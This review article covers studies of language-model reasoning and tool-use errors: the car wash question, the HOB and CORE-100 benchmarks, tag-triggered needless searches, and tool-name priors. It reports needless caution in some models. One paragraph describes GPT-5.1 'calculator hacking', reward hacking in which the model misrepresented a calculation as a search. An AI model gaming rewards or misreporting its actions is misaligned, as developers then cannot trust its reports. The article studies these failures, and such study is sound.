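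The seven models fell between these extremes. Their car wash curves had the same shape as their coffee shop curves but lay lower, so the need for the car made "drive" more likely without overriding the effect of distance. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for six models, all of which favoured walking at 10 metres and switched to driving between about 800 metres and 3 kilometres. The purpose of the trip affected Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B the most. Its score was on average 13.4 lower for the car wash than for the coffee shop, a very large difference on a logarithmic scale, but at 10 metres it still favoured walking by about 11 to 1.

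The earlier version also changed one part of the prompt at a time. Reversing the distance moved the score 9 to 38 times as far as reversing the goal. These ratios probably understate how much the goal matters. For Qwen3.5-27B, reversing the goal moved the score by 0.8, far less than the average gap between the two errands. The edited prompts may still have mentioned the car wash when they gave the distance, which would have left the goal fairly clear.

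The researchers also hid single words of the goal from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Words about washing pushed the model weakly towards "drive", while "car" and "vehicle" pushed it towards "walk". The model seems to be reacting to separate words more than understanding the errand. The scoring method doesn't let a model reason in writing before it answers, so these results describe its immediate leaning. A model that reasons first may decide differently.

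### Five hundred similar questions

To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 questions. In most of them, a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated condition. The cue may be that an option is near, fast or cheap, or that its name sounds right. In one question, a user wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and suggests carrying it alone. Fourteen models answered every question ten times, and a separate run of the language model Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

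The car wash type, in which some object has to be present at the destination, was the hardest. The models averaged 61.5% on it, compared with 82–93% on the other types. The earlier version of the paper used a stricter measure, which counted a question as correct only if all ten of a model's answers were right. By that measure, the average was 44.4% for the car wash type and between 52.9% and 71.6% for the others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score on this measure, 74.6%, although 86.0% of its individual answers were correct.

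Many questions also have a version without the hidden condition. In one, the user wants to pick up a car wash gift card instead of washing the car, so walking is fine. Under the strict measure, 12 of the 14 models did worse on these seemingly easier questions than on the trick questions, which suggests that some of their correct answers to the trick questions came from a tendency to choose the option that takes more effort.

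The grading makes this hard to judge. Two people regraded a sample of answers, and they agreed with the grading model least often on questions whose condition had been removed (87% of answers for one person and 75% for the other).

#### When the cue is a name

One of HOB's four cue families, "semantic match", concerns names. For example, an ordinary gas station cannot repair a flat tyre, though it sounds like a place for car trouble. Under the strict measure, the models averaged 59.0% on this family, almost the same as on nearness (59.1%) and lower than on speed (61.4%) or cost (68.1%).

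The comparison is weak because the researchers found natural-sounding questions for only one of the five types of condition in this family. The family's score could reflect that type of condition as much as the influence of the names.

Li and colleagues also ran a sweep like the one for distance, with seven descriptions of a gas station that ranged from a small convenience store to a full-service station with a car care centre. As the description sounded more car-related, most models shifted towards recommending the station over a mechanic, with Qwen3-4B shifting the most. The current version of the paper rightly draws no conclusion from this sweep. A station with a car care centre may well repair tyres, so the shift could be a reasonable use of the description.

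### The couch and the lamp

In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten models on CORE-100, a more careful set of 100 scenarios with four versions each. One scenario involves moving a couch, which is too heavy to carry. The version with the couch is called Active because the unstated condition applies. In the Removed version, a lamp replaces the couch and is easy to carry.

The model has to pick one of two given options, so a simple program can score the answer. This avoids relying on a language model as the grader, whose judgments can change with its instructions. When GPT-5.4 graded 120 answers to Removed questions, it agreed with the program on all of them under neutral instructions, but on only 25 when its instructions included the condition from the Active version.

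Each scenario has one option that respects the condition, here called the cautious option. For the couch, that means not carrying it by hand. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose the cautious option in the Active version, and p_R the share that choose it in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that picks the cautious option exactly when caution is needed scores 1. A model that always picks it has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so it scores 0, as does a model that never picks it.

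Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every Active answer, so its p_A is 1.000. In the Removed versions, it chose correctly 81.6% of the time and was needlessly cautious the other 18.4%, so its selectivity is 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the same calculation gives 0.804 − 0.394 = 0.410.

The last two columns of the table count scenarios by the option a model usually chose in each version.

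| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Cautious in both versions | Cautious in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 23 | 6 |
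| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the trick questions alone, with a perfect score, but fourth on the pairs, because in 19 scenarios it usually stayed cautious after the reason for caution was gone. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-120B on the trick questions but has lower selectivity. Although Llama 4 Scout scored 80% on the trick questions, it usually made the right choice in both versions in only 41 of the 100 scenarios.

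Some of the needless caution may be reasonable, since people showed a little of it too. The trained raters who helped build the set chose the cautious option in 96.5% of Active and 9.8% of Removed answers, a selectivity of 0.867. That figure overstates their selectivity, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. With 100 scenarios, differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

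### Why models answer "walk"

The model may answer "walk" because the distance is so prominent that it outweighs everything else in the prompt. Or it may fail to infer that the car has to be there, which leaves the distance as the only basis for its answer. A default to caution cannot explain this answer, and mainly explains why models get trick questions right without detecting the trick.

The other two versions in CORE-100 help separate the first two explanations. One states the hidden condition, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The other adds a clause for emphasis but does not state the condition. Emphasis changed each model's accuracy by less than 0.03. Compared with emphasis alone, stating the condition raised accuracy by 0.161 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.124 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.107 for Qwen3-32B. With the condition stated, every model chose correctly at least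 95% of the time. So the models could use the condition once it was in the text, and when they failed, it was usually because they had not supplied it themselves.

The evidence on how much a cue's prominence matters is mixed. In the sweep, changing the distance clearly changed the models' answers, but in HOB, stronger cues did not reliably do more harm. Under the strict measure, the models averaged 62.8% with strong cues, 56.2% with medium ones and 59.6% with weak ones.

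Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found more support for the first explanation. They wrote 1,145 requests for impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models spotted the problem and declined. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in only 54.8% of cases. These rates do not show how often models fail this way in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed. The test also does not penalize models for being too suspicious, because every task is impossible.

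Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, did this on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the same facts without the original task. Each model recognised the problem more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models possessed. But they had picked cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so the high rate is unsurprising and is little evidence about the many cases in which a model noticed nothing.

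This also happens in the car wash answers. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk". The main problem, at least in CORE-100, therefore seems to be that models don't supply the condition, but a model can supply it and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

### Naming the task before answering

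If models fail because they never write the condition down, a prompt that makes them write it down should help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 runs for each type of prompt. One prompt told the model to work through the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR), which job applicants use to prepare for interviews.

| Prompt | "Drive", out of 20 |
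|---|---|
| Question only | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 |

Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs even though the facts about the user included that her car was parked in the driveway at home, so uncertainty about where the car was cannot be the main reason for its mistake. With STAR, the answer depended on the line about the task, which was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

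The difference between 17 and 6 is too large to attribute to chance, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 is about 64% to 95%. Jo also attributes a further 10 percentage points to the facts about the user and 5 to the retrieved background, but those gains are only two runs and one run, which is too small a difference to attribute to either addition.

The benefit did not carry over to a real product's prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs with the short STAR prompt. When Jo put the same STAR instructions inside an interview-coaching service's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

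Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One answer from a separate trial is consistent with this. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR headings, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. If software acted on the first line of an agent's answer, the order would matter even more.

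But the long prompt also set a word limit and told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo did not vary the order of answer and reasoning on its own. The follow-up did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so the model's perfect score cannot be credited to STAR. Both studies tested a single question on models from a single developer.

#### Prompts that only add caution

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on pairs, where added caution does not count as an improvement. In the earlier version of their paper, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised its HOB score from 81.7% to 88.0%. On CORE-100, the same instruction raised the model's p_A by only 0.004 and its p_R by 0.049, so the model became slightly less selective.

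The researchers had planned 12 such comparisons in advance, with three prompts and four models. Only one gain remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041.

Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most noticeable object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often in the Removed versions. The prompt had no effect on the Active versions, so a test made up only of trick questions would have shown almost no change.

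### Models later in 2026

By May 2026, whether a model answered correctly depended heavily on its settings. The newsletter writer chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, ran a variant of the question 51 times in consumer chat apps and scored 21 of the answers as failures. In OpenAI's app, GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with "thinking" off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both times. With thinking off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so they probably shared some part of the system and should not count as four separate failures. Reasoning also didn't help Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, which failed in all three of its modes.

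Opper's later poll, *I need to wash my car*, gives one answer from each of four models. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving, and xAI's Grok 4.3 recommended walking. The developers of all four have since released newer models, but no comparable results for those seem to be public.

Even a perfect record on this question would now be hard to interpret, because a model may have learned the answer without getting better at similar problems. Claude Fable 5 called the question "a fun little logic trap" after it had been circulating online for months.

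The new scenarios in CORE-100 are better evidence, and the models of mid-2026 differ widely on them. In 16 of the scenarios, as in the car wash question, something has to be present at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the Active versions of these 16 correctly every time. GPT-5.4 answered them correctly 47% of the time, although it made no mistakes on the Active versions of the other 84 scenarios.

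## Agents trained to search whenever a tag appears

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues trained a small agent that could search the web, and they put the same tag on every factual question it practised on. When they later put the tag on mathematics problems, the agent often searched the web for those too. The researchers created this link themselves, but nobody outside the companies concerned can say which training examples taught the models in the car wash studies to link a short distance with walking.

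### A reward for the final answer only

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For agents with tools, the score often depends only on the final answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose an agent tries a factual question eight times. In five attempts it searches the web and answers correctly, and in the other three it guesses wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.625, so the correct attempts are 0.375 above average and the wrong ones are 0.625 below. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the five correct attempts more likely, including the decision to search.

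Now suppose the question is an easy sum, and the agent gets it right in all eight attempts but runs a needless web search in four of them. Every attempt scores 1, which is also the average, so the agent learns nothing from the question and the needless searches go unpenalized.

The same point follows from the formula for the agent's expected reward:

P(R = 1 | x) = Σ π(T | x) · P(R = 1 | x, T)

Here x is the question, π(T | x) is the probability that the agent picks tool T, and the last factor is its chance of a correct answer with that tool. The sum is over all tools. If the agent is right 90% of the time with or without a search, its expected reward is 0.9 however often it searches.

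Yang and colleagues write their two conditions for a spurious tool choice in the same notation. They split the question into its actual content, x_c, and an irrelevant cue, a, and call the tool T_s:

π(T_s | x_c, a) ≫ π(T_s | x_c)

P(R = 1 | x_c, T_s) ≤ P(R = 1 | x_c, T ≠ T_s)

The cue must make the agent much more likely to use the tool (first line), and using it must bring no advantage (second line). The definition sets no threshold for "much more likely", so one has to judge the size of the difference case by case.

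### A tag on every factual question

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. It had one tool for searching the web and another for running short Python programs. Its training set contained 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset.

In each training run, the researchers attached one tag to all the questions of one kind and left the other kind untagged. Three of the six tags suggested looking something up: a source label reading `WEB_INDEX_742`, the word `REFERENCE`, and an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the word `CODE`, and `#!/usr/bin/python3`, a line that opens many Python scripts. The wording of the tags did not indicate whether a question needed a tool.

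Training was short, with 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the agent saw each question about twice. It made eight attempts each time. Afterwards the researchers gave it each test question with and without the tag, and measured the tag's effect as the difference in tool-call rates. The tests also included two datasets that the agent had not trained on, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 2Wiki (factual questions).

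The agents that had seen search-like tags on factual questions searched far more often when the same tag appeared on a mathematics problem.

| Tag | DeepMath, without the tag | DeepMath, with the tag | GSM8K, without the tag | GSM8K, with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| `REFERENCE` | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

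The wording of the tags alone cannot explain this. Before training, the model's search rate on GSM8K problems with the web-index label was 0.1%. After training on the same factual questions without any tags, the rate was 1.5%. The large effect appeared only when the label had accompanied those questions in training.

The tag was some evidence that a web search would help, since every tagged question in the agent's training was factual. But a school mathematics problem is much better evidence that a search won't help, and the agent's input included the whole problem.

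These searches were hard to detect from the final answers. The agent trained with the web-index label solved 84.4% of the GSM8K problems without the label and 83.0% with it, although the label raised its search rate more than 40-fold.

The answer instruction did more damage, lowering accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 percentage points, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so needless searches probably don't explain the whole loss. The instruction alone doesn't seem to be responsible either, because an agent trained without tags scored 89.2% with or without it. Perhaps the agent trained with tags had also learned to treat tagged questions as factual in other ways, for example by working through them less carefully.

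The code-like tags, which had accompanied the mathematics problems in training, had little effect on Python calls by comparison. On Natural Questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points and `CODE` raised it by 0.7. The script line raised the rate by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags and by 3.4 points in the untrained model. Most of that increase seems to come from an association with Python that the model had before this training.

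### Swapping the tags

The difference between search and Python has two obvious explanations. The agent may have formed a shortcut only for a tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on DeepMath. Alternatively, the code-like tags may have been poor cues.

To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the tags. They trained new agents with the code-like tags on the factual questions and the search-like tags on the mathematics problems. With the original runs, this gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows the range of the tags' effects, in percentage points, across three tags and two test collections.

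| Tags | On factual questions in training: effect on needless searches | On mathematics problems in training: effect on needless Python calls |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Code-like | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The effect was large only when the tag was search-like and the agent had learned to use a search tool. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence with a tool makes a shortcut possible and that a tag that fits the tool makes it stronger. The effect nearly disappeared when either was missing, so the figures support a role for both but don't show that the roles differ in this way.

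The test also cannot show whether a tag that fits the action strengthens the shortcut or one that doesn't fit weakens it. When the researchers put `CODE` on a mathematics problem, both the word and the problem suggested Python, which may have counteracted a learned habit of searching. A meaningless tag would help settle this, as neutral names do for tools. If an agent trained with a random string on factual questions also searched needlessly, the tag's meaning would matter less than it seems.

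The answer instruction fits poorly with the idea that a tag's meaning matters. It is mainly a formatting rule, though Yang and colleagues note that document-retrieval systems often use the same format. Yet on DeepMath it raised searches slightly more than the explicit web-index label did. It was also the only tag that came after the question and the only one that was a full instruction rather than a short label. Either difference could have made it more influential.

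#### Competence or improvement

"Competence" may be the wrong word for what the agent had gained, because it started out better at mathematics. Before training, the model solved about 58% of the DeepMath problems and answered about 25% of the Natural Questions correctly. But the agent improved on the factual questions and not on the mathematics, probably because searching helped. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever comes before a reward, so a tag that is always present when searching leads to a reward can become part of the habit. If running Python rarely made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, the agent had little reason to associate a code-like tag with running it.

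Yang and colleagues also suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. This is plausible, but their evidence is a comparison between two tasks that differ in many other ways. Measuring the tag's effect repeatedly during one training run would test the idea more directly, as would training an agent long enough to improve at mathematics with Python and then testing the code-like tags again.

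### How reliable the tag has to be

In the runs described so far, the tag appeared on every question of one kind and on none of the other. Real training data would rarely be so clear-cut, so Yang and colleagues varied the share of questions with the answer instruction that called for a search. At 80%, for example, one in five of these questions was a mathematics problem.

| Share of tagged questions that called for a search | Effect on searches, DeepMath | Effect on searches, GSM8K |
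|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect was clear at 80% and above, and almost absent at 70% and below. Yang and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold above which training amplifies the link between tag and tool. However, each row comes from a single training run, and with a different random seed the shortcut might form at 70% or fail to form at 80%. The researchers also tested only one tag in this way, so the location of any threshold is quite uncertain.

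The 80% and 90% rows are better evidence than the 100% row that a reward for the final answer alone fails to remove the shortcut, because the agent met tagged mathematics problems in training and the shortcut still formed. At 100%, the shortcut survived mainly because the agent never met a tagged mathematics problem in training, so even a reward that punished needless calls could not have punished a search on one.

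A nearly perfect pairing could also arise by accident. Developers often combine data from several sources, each with its own layout, and one source may contain mostly questions that need a search. The answer instruction could differ between such sources. It is unknown whether this has produced a similar shortcut in any released model.

### A penalty for needless calls

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcut by adding a penalty to the reward. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, acted as a judge during training. It saw the question, the tool and what the agent had sent to the tool, and decided whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. The agent lost 0.5 points for each call that the judge considered unnecessary:

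total reward = 1 or 0 for the answer − 0.5 × (number of needless calls)

A correct answer is worth 0.5 with one needless call, 0 with two, and −0.5 with three. A correct answer with three needless calls is therefore worth less than a wrong answer with no calls.

With this penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems fell to between 0% and 0.3%, with or without the tag. The agent trained with the web-index label solved 92.8% of tagged GSM8K problems, compared with 83.0% without the penalty. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same or improved compared with training without tags. This holds in most comparisons, but on tagged DeepMath problems the agent with the web-index label scored 55.2%, while the agent trained without tags scored 59.0%.

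A more serious gap is that the published results for the penalty cover only mathematics, where the agent should hardly ever search. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would show the same low search rates. Ruling this out would require its search rate and accuracy on factual questions.

This is a real possibility because every tagged question in these runs was factual, so the judge never saw a search on a tagged mathematics problem. Most of the pressure against searching after the tag must have come from factual questions that the judge thought a competent model could answer from memory. That pressure may have taught the agent to ignore the tag, since searching now earned a reward on some tagged questions and a penalty on others. It may also have taught the agent to search less in general.

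The judge's standard makes the second outcome more likely. A "competent model" may know far more than a model with 7 billion parameters. Suppose the small agent has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly from memory and a 60% chance after a search, but the judge considers the search unnecessary. Guessing then earns 0.2 on average, and searching earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 after the penalty. The agent therefore gets more reward by guessing, even though searching would triple its chance of being right.

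*ToolVision* (2026), a training method for models that use image tools, avoids this problem by rewarding tool use only on questions where tools have been found to help the particular model being trained. The method first measures how reliably that model answers without tools, because one model may need a tool to read the text in a picture while a stronger model can answer directly.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, take a similar approach with search and Python. For each training question, their method collects 16 attempts, at least two of which must do without tools. It then multiplies the reward for each attempt by

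d + (1 − d) · ε

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, and ε is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each call beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. If ε is 0.6 and every attempt was correct, the reward falls by 40%. If 15 of the 16 attempts failed, it falls by only 2.5%, so the agent can still explore tools on hard questions.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and raised their average scores. But the reduction was small on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Yang and colleagues used, still made 1.01 calls per GSM8K problem, compared with 1.08 after ordinary GRPO. Before training, it had solved 90.2% of these problems without tools. There are no published tests of this method or *ToolVision* with misleading tags, so it is unclear whether they would remove a shortcut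 or only make needless calls somewhat rarer.

### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have repeated the tag experiment on a larger model. Other studies from 2026 support parts of the explanation, but none covers all of it.

The best evidence concerns the reward. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that needless tool calls became more common during training with a final-answer reward. A reward that also took efficiency into account cut tool calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, without reducing accuracy. The problem with final-answer rewards is therefore not confined to the smallest models. But the study measured needless calls in general and did not test whether particular words set them off.

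Zeng and colleagues also counted tool calls on GSM8K problems that each model could usually solve without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44, Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98. This range suggests that needless tool use depends on how a company trains its models and is not an inevitable result of greater ability. All four companies have since released newer models.

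An odd use of a tool can also persist across several releases of a leading model. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the behavior in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. It is not known to depend on any word in the prompt, so it is not an example of a tag shortcut.

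Two other studies show that single words can strongly affect whether a model uses a tool, but in both the words carry real information. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed one verb in programming requests. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They found the same pattern in seven models from three families. They had kept only pairs of requests in which changing the verb flipped the decision, so the results don't show how often this happens. The verb also changes what the user is asking for, so a good agent should respond to it.

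The study suggests one way a tag could work. In Qwen3-8B, the decision to call a tool depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activations. When Gong and colleagues added this pattern, the model called tools for requests it would otherwise have answered in text. A tag could have a similar effect if training had made it produce the same pattern, but nobody has looked for that pattern in the agents that Yang and colleagues trained.

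The closest parallel in commercial products involves words about time. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, which the models probably could not know from training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. They searched for 98–99% of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", compared with 77–82% of those that did not.

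Searching when a question contains "latest" is usually sensible, because the word suggests that the answer may have changed since the model's training. The two groups also contained different questions, so these words may not explain the whole gap. A paired test could add "latest" to general-knowledge questions whose answers never change and count the extra searches. The existing data are not enough to isolate the effect of these words, since only one of the 200 general-knowledge questions contained a word of this kind.

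## Agents that call a tool by the name they expect

In the tag experiment, researchers deliberately linked a tag to a tool. Ordinary training creates similar links between functions and names, because a tool that reports the weather usually has a name like `get_weather`. A model that has learned such a link may expect a particular name before it reads its tool list. If the right tool has a different name, the model may call the expected name anyway, or pick a listed tool with a similar name.

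### Hiding the names during training

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in small models trained to call functions. Suppose the training examples contain a function `fetch_data` that reads a user's records from a database. The model may later choose another function with the same name, even though that function gets its data from an outside service. Parameter names can mislead in the same way. A model that has learned to write `timeout` as a whole number of seconds may write 10 for a function that expects the text "10s".

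To measure how much xLAM-1B-fc, a small model built for calling functions, relied on names, the researchers replaced every function and parameter name in a test set with a random string. The model's performance dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

Their remedy, function masking, makes the same replacement during training. Each function and parameter gets a random name, and the correct answer changes to match. Memorising names no longer helps, so the model has to learn to use the descriptions. In a test with different amounts of masking, heavy masking slowed learning on the benchmark used for training but improved results on another.

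The scores of the models trained this way, also called Hammer, fell much less when the test names were replaced with random strings. The models also did better with some unfamiliar tools. On the Nexus Raven benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version built on a DeepSeek coding model scored 93.8 out of 100 for choosing functions. The comparable xLAM model, also built on a DeepSeek coding model and trained on the same main data set, scored 54.1. Masking may not explain the whole gain, because Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 training examples in which no available function fitted the request. The average difference across benchmarks between the two smallest models of this kind was only about three points.

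### One currency tool in six versions

Two years later, Qi, Tang and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models still had this problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B. For each of about 1,000 requests, they prepared six versions of the tool list ("configurations"). The correct tool was always available.

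In one request, the user wants the conversion rate from euros to dollars on January 1, 2022. The original list has three tools. `convert` converts an amount at the latest rate, `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate` gives the latest rate, and `currency_conversion.get_rate`, the correct choice, gives the rate on a specified date. The table shows how the list changes in this example and how often each model chose a wrong tool across all requests.

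| Configuration | Change in the currency example | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| New name | The correct tool becomes `fx_historical_lookup` | 50.4% | 47.6% |
| New description | The description refers to a "valuation date" and a "mid-market reference rate" | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| New argument names | `date` becomes `temporal_ref`, for example | 26.5% | 20.9% |
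| All three changes | New name, description and argument names | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Distractors | `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` and `conversion_rate_history` join the list | 38.0% | 36.0% |

For the two configurations with new argument names, Qi and colleagues report a combined error rate that also counts wrong arguments:

combined rate = s + (1 − s) · u

Here s is the share of requests for which the model calls the wrong tool, and u is the share of calls to the right tool that have wrong arguments. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with new argument names, the combined rate is 46.2% and u is 26.8%, so s is 26.5%, the value in the table.

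Changing only the tool's name more than doubled the wrong choices in both models. Also changing the description and argument names did not raise the number further, so the name seems to have caused most of the increase. The description of `fx_historical_lookup` was still the original, so the models had the information they needed to avoid these mistakes.

The rates combine two kinds of mistake with different consequences. If the agent calls `currency_conversion.get_rate` after the renaming, the software finds no such tool and can report an error. If it calls `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, the software returns today's rate for a question about 2022, and the user may not notice. Without separate counts, it is unclear how many mistakes would have gone undetected.

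As with the invoice tools, the increase may be because the agents no longer had a helpful name, or because they were drawn to a familiar one that they remembered or could still see in a neighbouring tool. The study did not include a version with neutral labels, so these two effects can't be separated.

The distractors raised wrong choices by 15 to 17 percentage points. Their names were chosen to resemble names the models were likely to expect, but their descriptions also overlapped with the correct tool's, and each list grew by two or three tools. Adding the same number of tools with unrelated names would show how much of the increase came from the resemblance. Some of the wrong choices may also have been understandable, since a tool called `conversion_rate_history` sounds like a good way to find the rate on a past date.

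### Measuring what a model expects

Qi and colleagues measured these expectations by hiding the tool list. They gave a model a request, asked for a tool call, and sampled ten answers. The prior strength is the frequency of the most common tool among them:

prior strength = (answers that name the most common tool) / 10

If seven of the ten answers call `get_weather`, the prior strength is 0.7. Across 300 requests, the average prior strength for six models ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. The models often chose the same name although nothing in the input required it.

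Guessing a tool's usual name is sensible when the model has no list of tools to consult, and the guess is often close to the real name. It becomes a problem if the model keeps using the guessed name after the list shows a different one.

To test for this, the researchers prepared two lists of tools for each request. The matching list included the right tool under the name the model expected, while the conflicting list included an equivalent tool with a different name and a reworded description. They then sorted the requests by prior strength into five groups of about 60.

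| Prior strength | LLaMA-3.1-8B, matching | LLaMA-3.1-8B, conflicting | Qwen-3.5-9B, matching | Qwen-3.5-9B, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 5.0% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 16.8% |
| Second | 6.2% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 34.0% |
| Third | 4.8% | 52.4% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Fourth | 5.5% | 67.8% | 4.8% | 65.0% |
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 79.0% | 4.5% | 75.4% |

The models rarely chose a wrong tool when the list matched their expectation, however strong that expectation was, but when the list conflicted with it, wrong choices rose steadily with the strength of the expectation. This pattern is better evidence that the models chose by name than the doubling in the first test. If the new names were simply hard to understand, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to depend so strongly on what the model had guessed without the list.

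Another possible explanation is that the new names were less helpful in the group with the strongest expectations. A model may have a strong expectation mainly where a function has one obvious name, and any replacement for that name is likely to sound odd. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would change the strength of the expectation without changing the tool list, which is difficult in a model that has already been trained.

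The expectation alone does not determine the choice, either. The larger models in the study, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, had stronger expectations on average than the smaller ones from the same families. Yet when expectations were in the strongest fifth, the larger models chose wrongly less often than the smaller ones, in 63.2% and 60.4% of conflicting cases respectively.

### Five fixes that made other cases worse

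Qi and colleagues tested five existing methods for reducing wrong tool calls, each trained or calibrated on tools with their standard names and descriptions. Relign, PALADIN and Gorilla train the model further. LinSteer and PRISMS adjust the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its weights.

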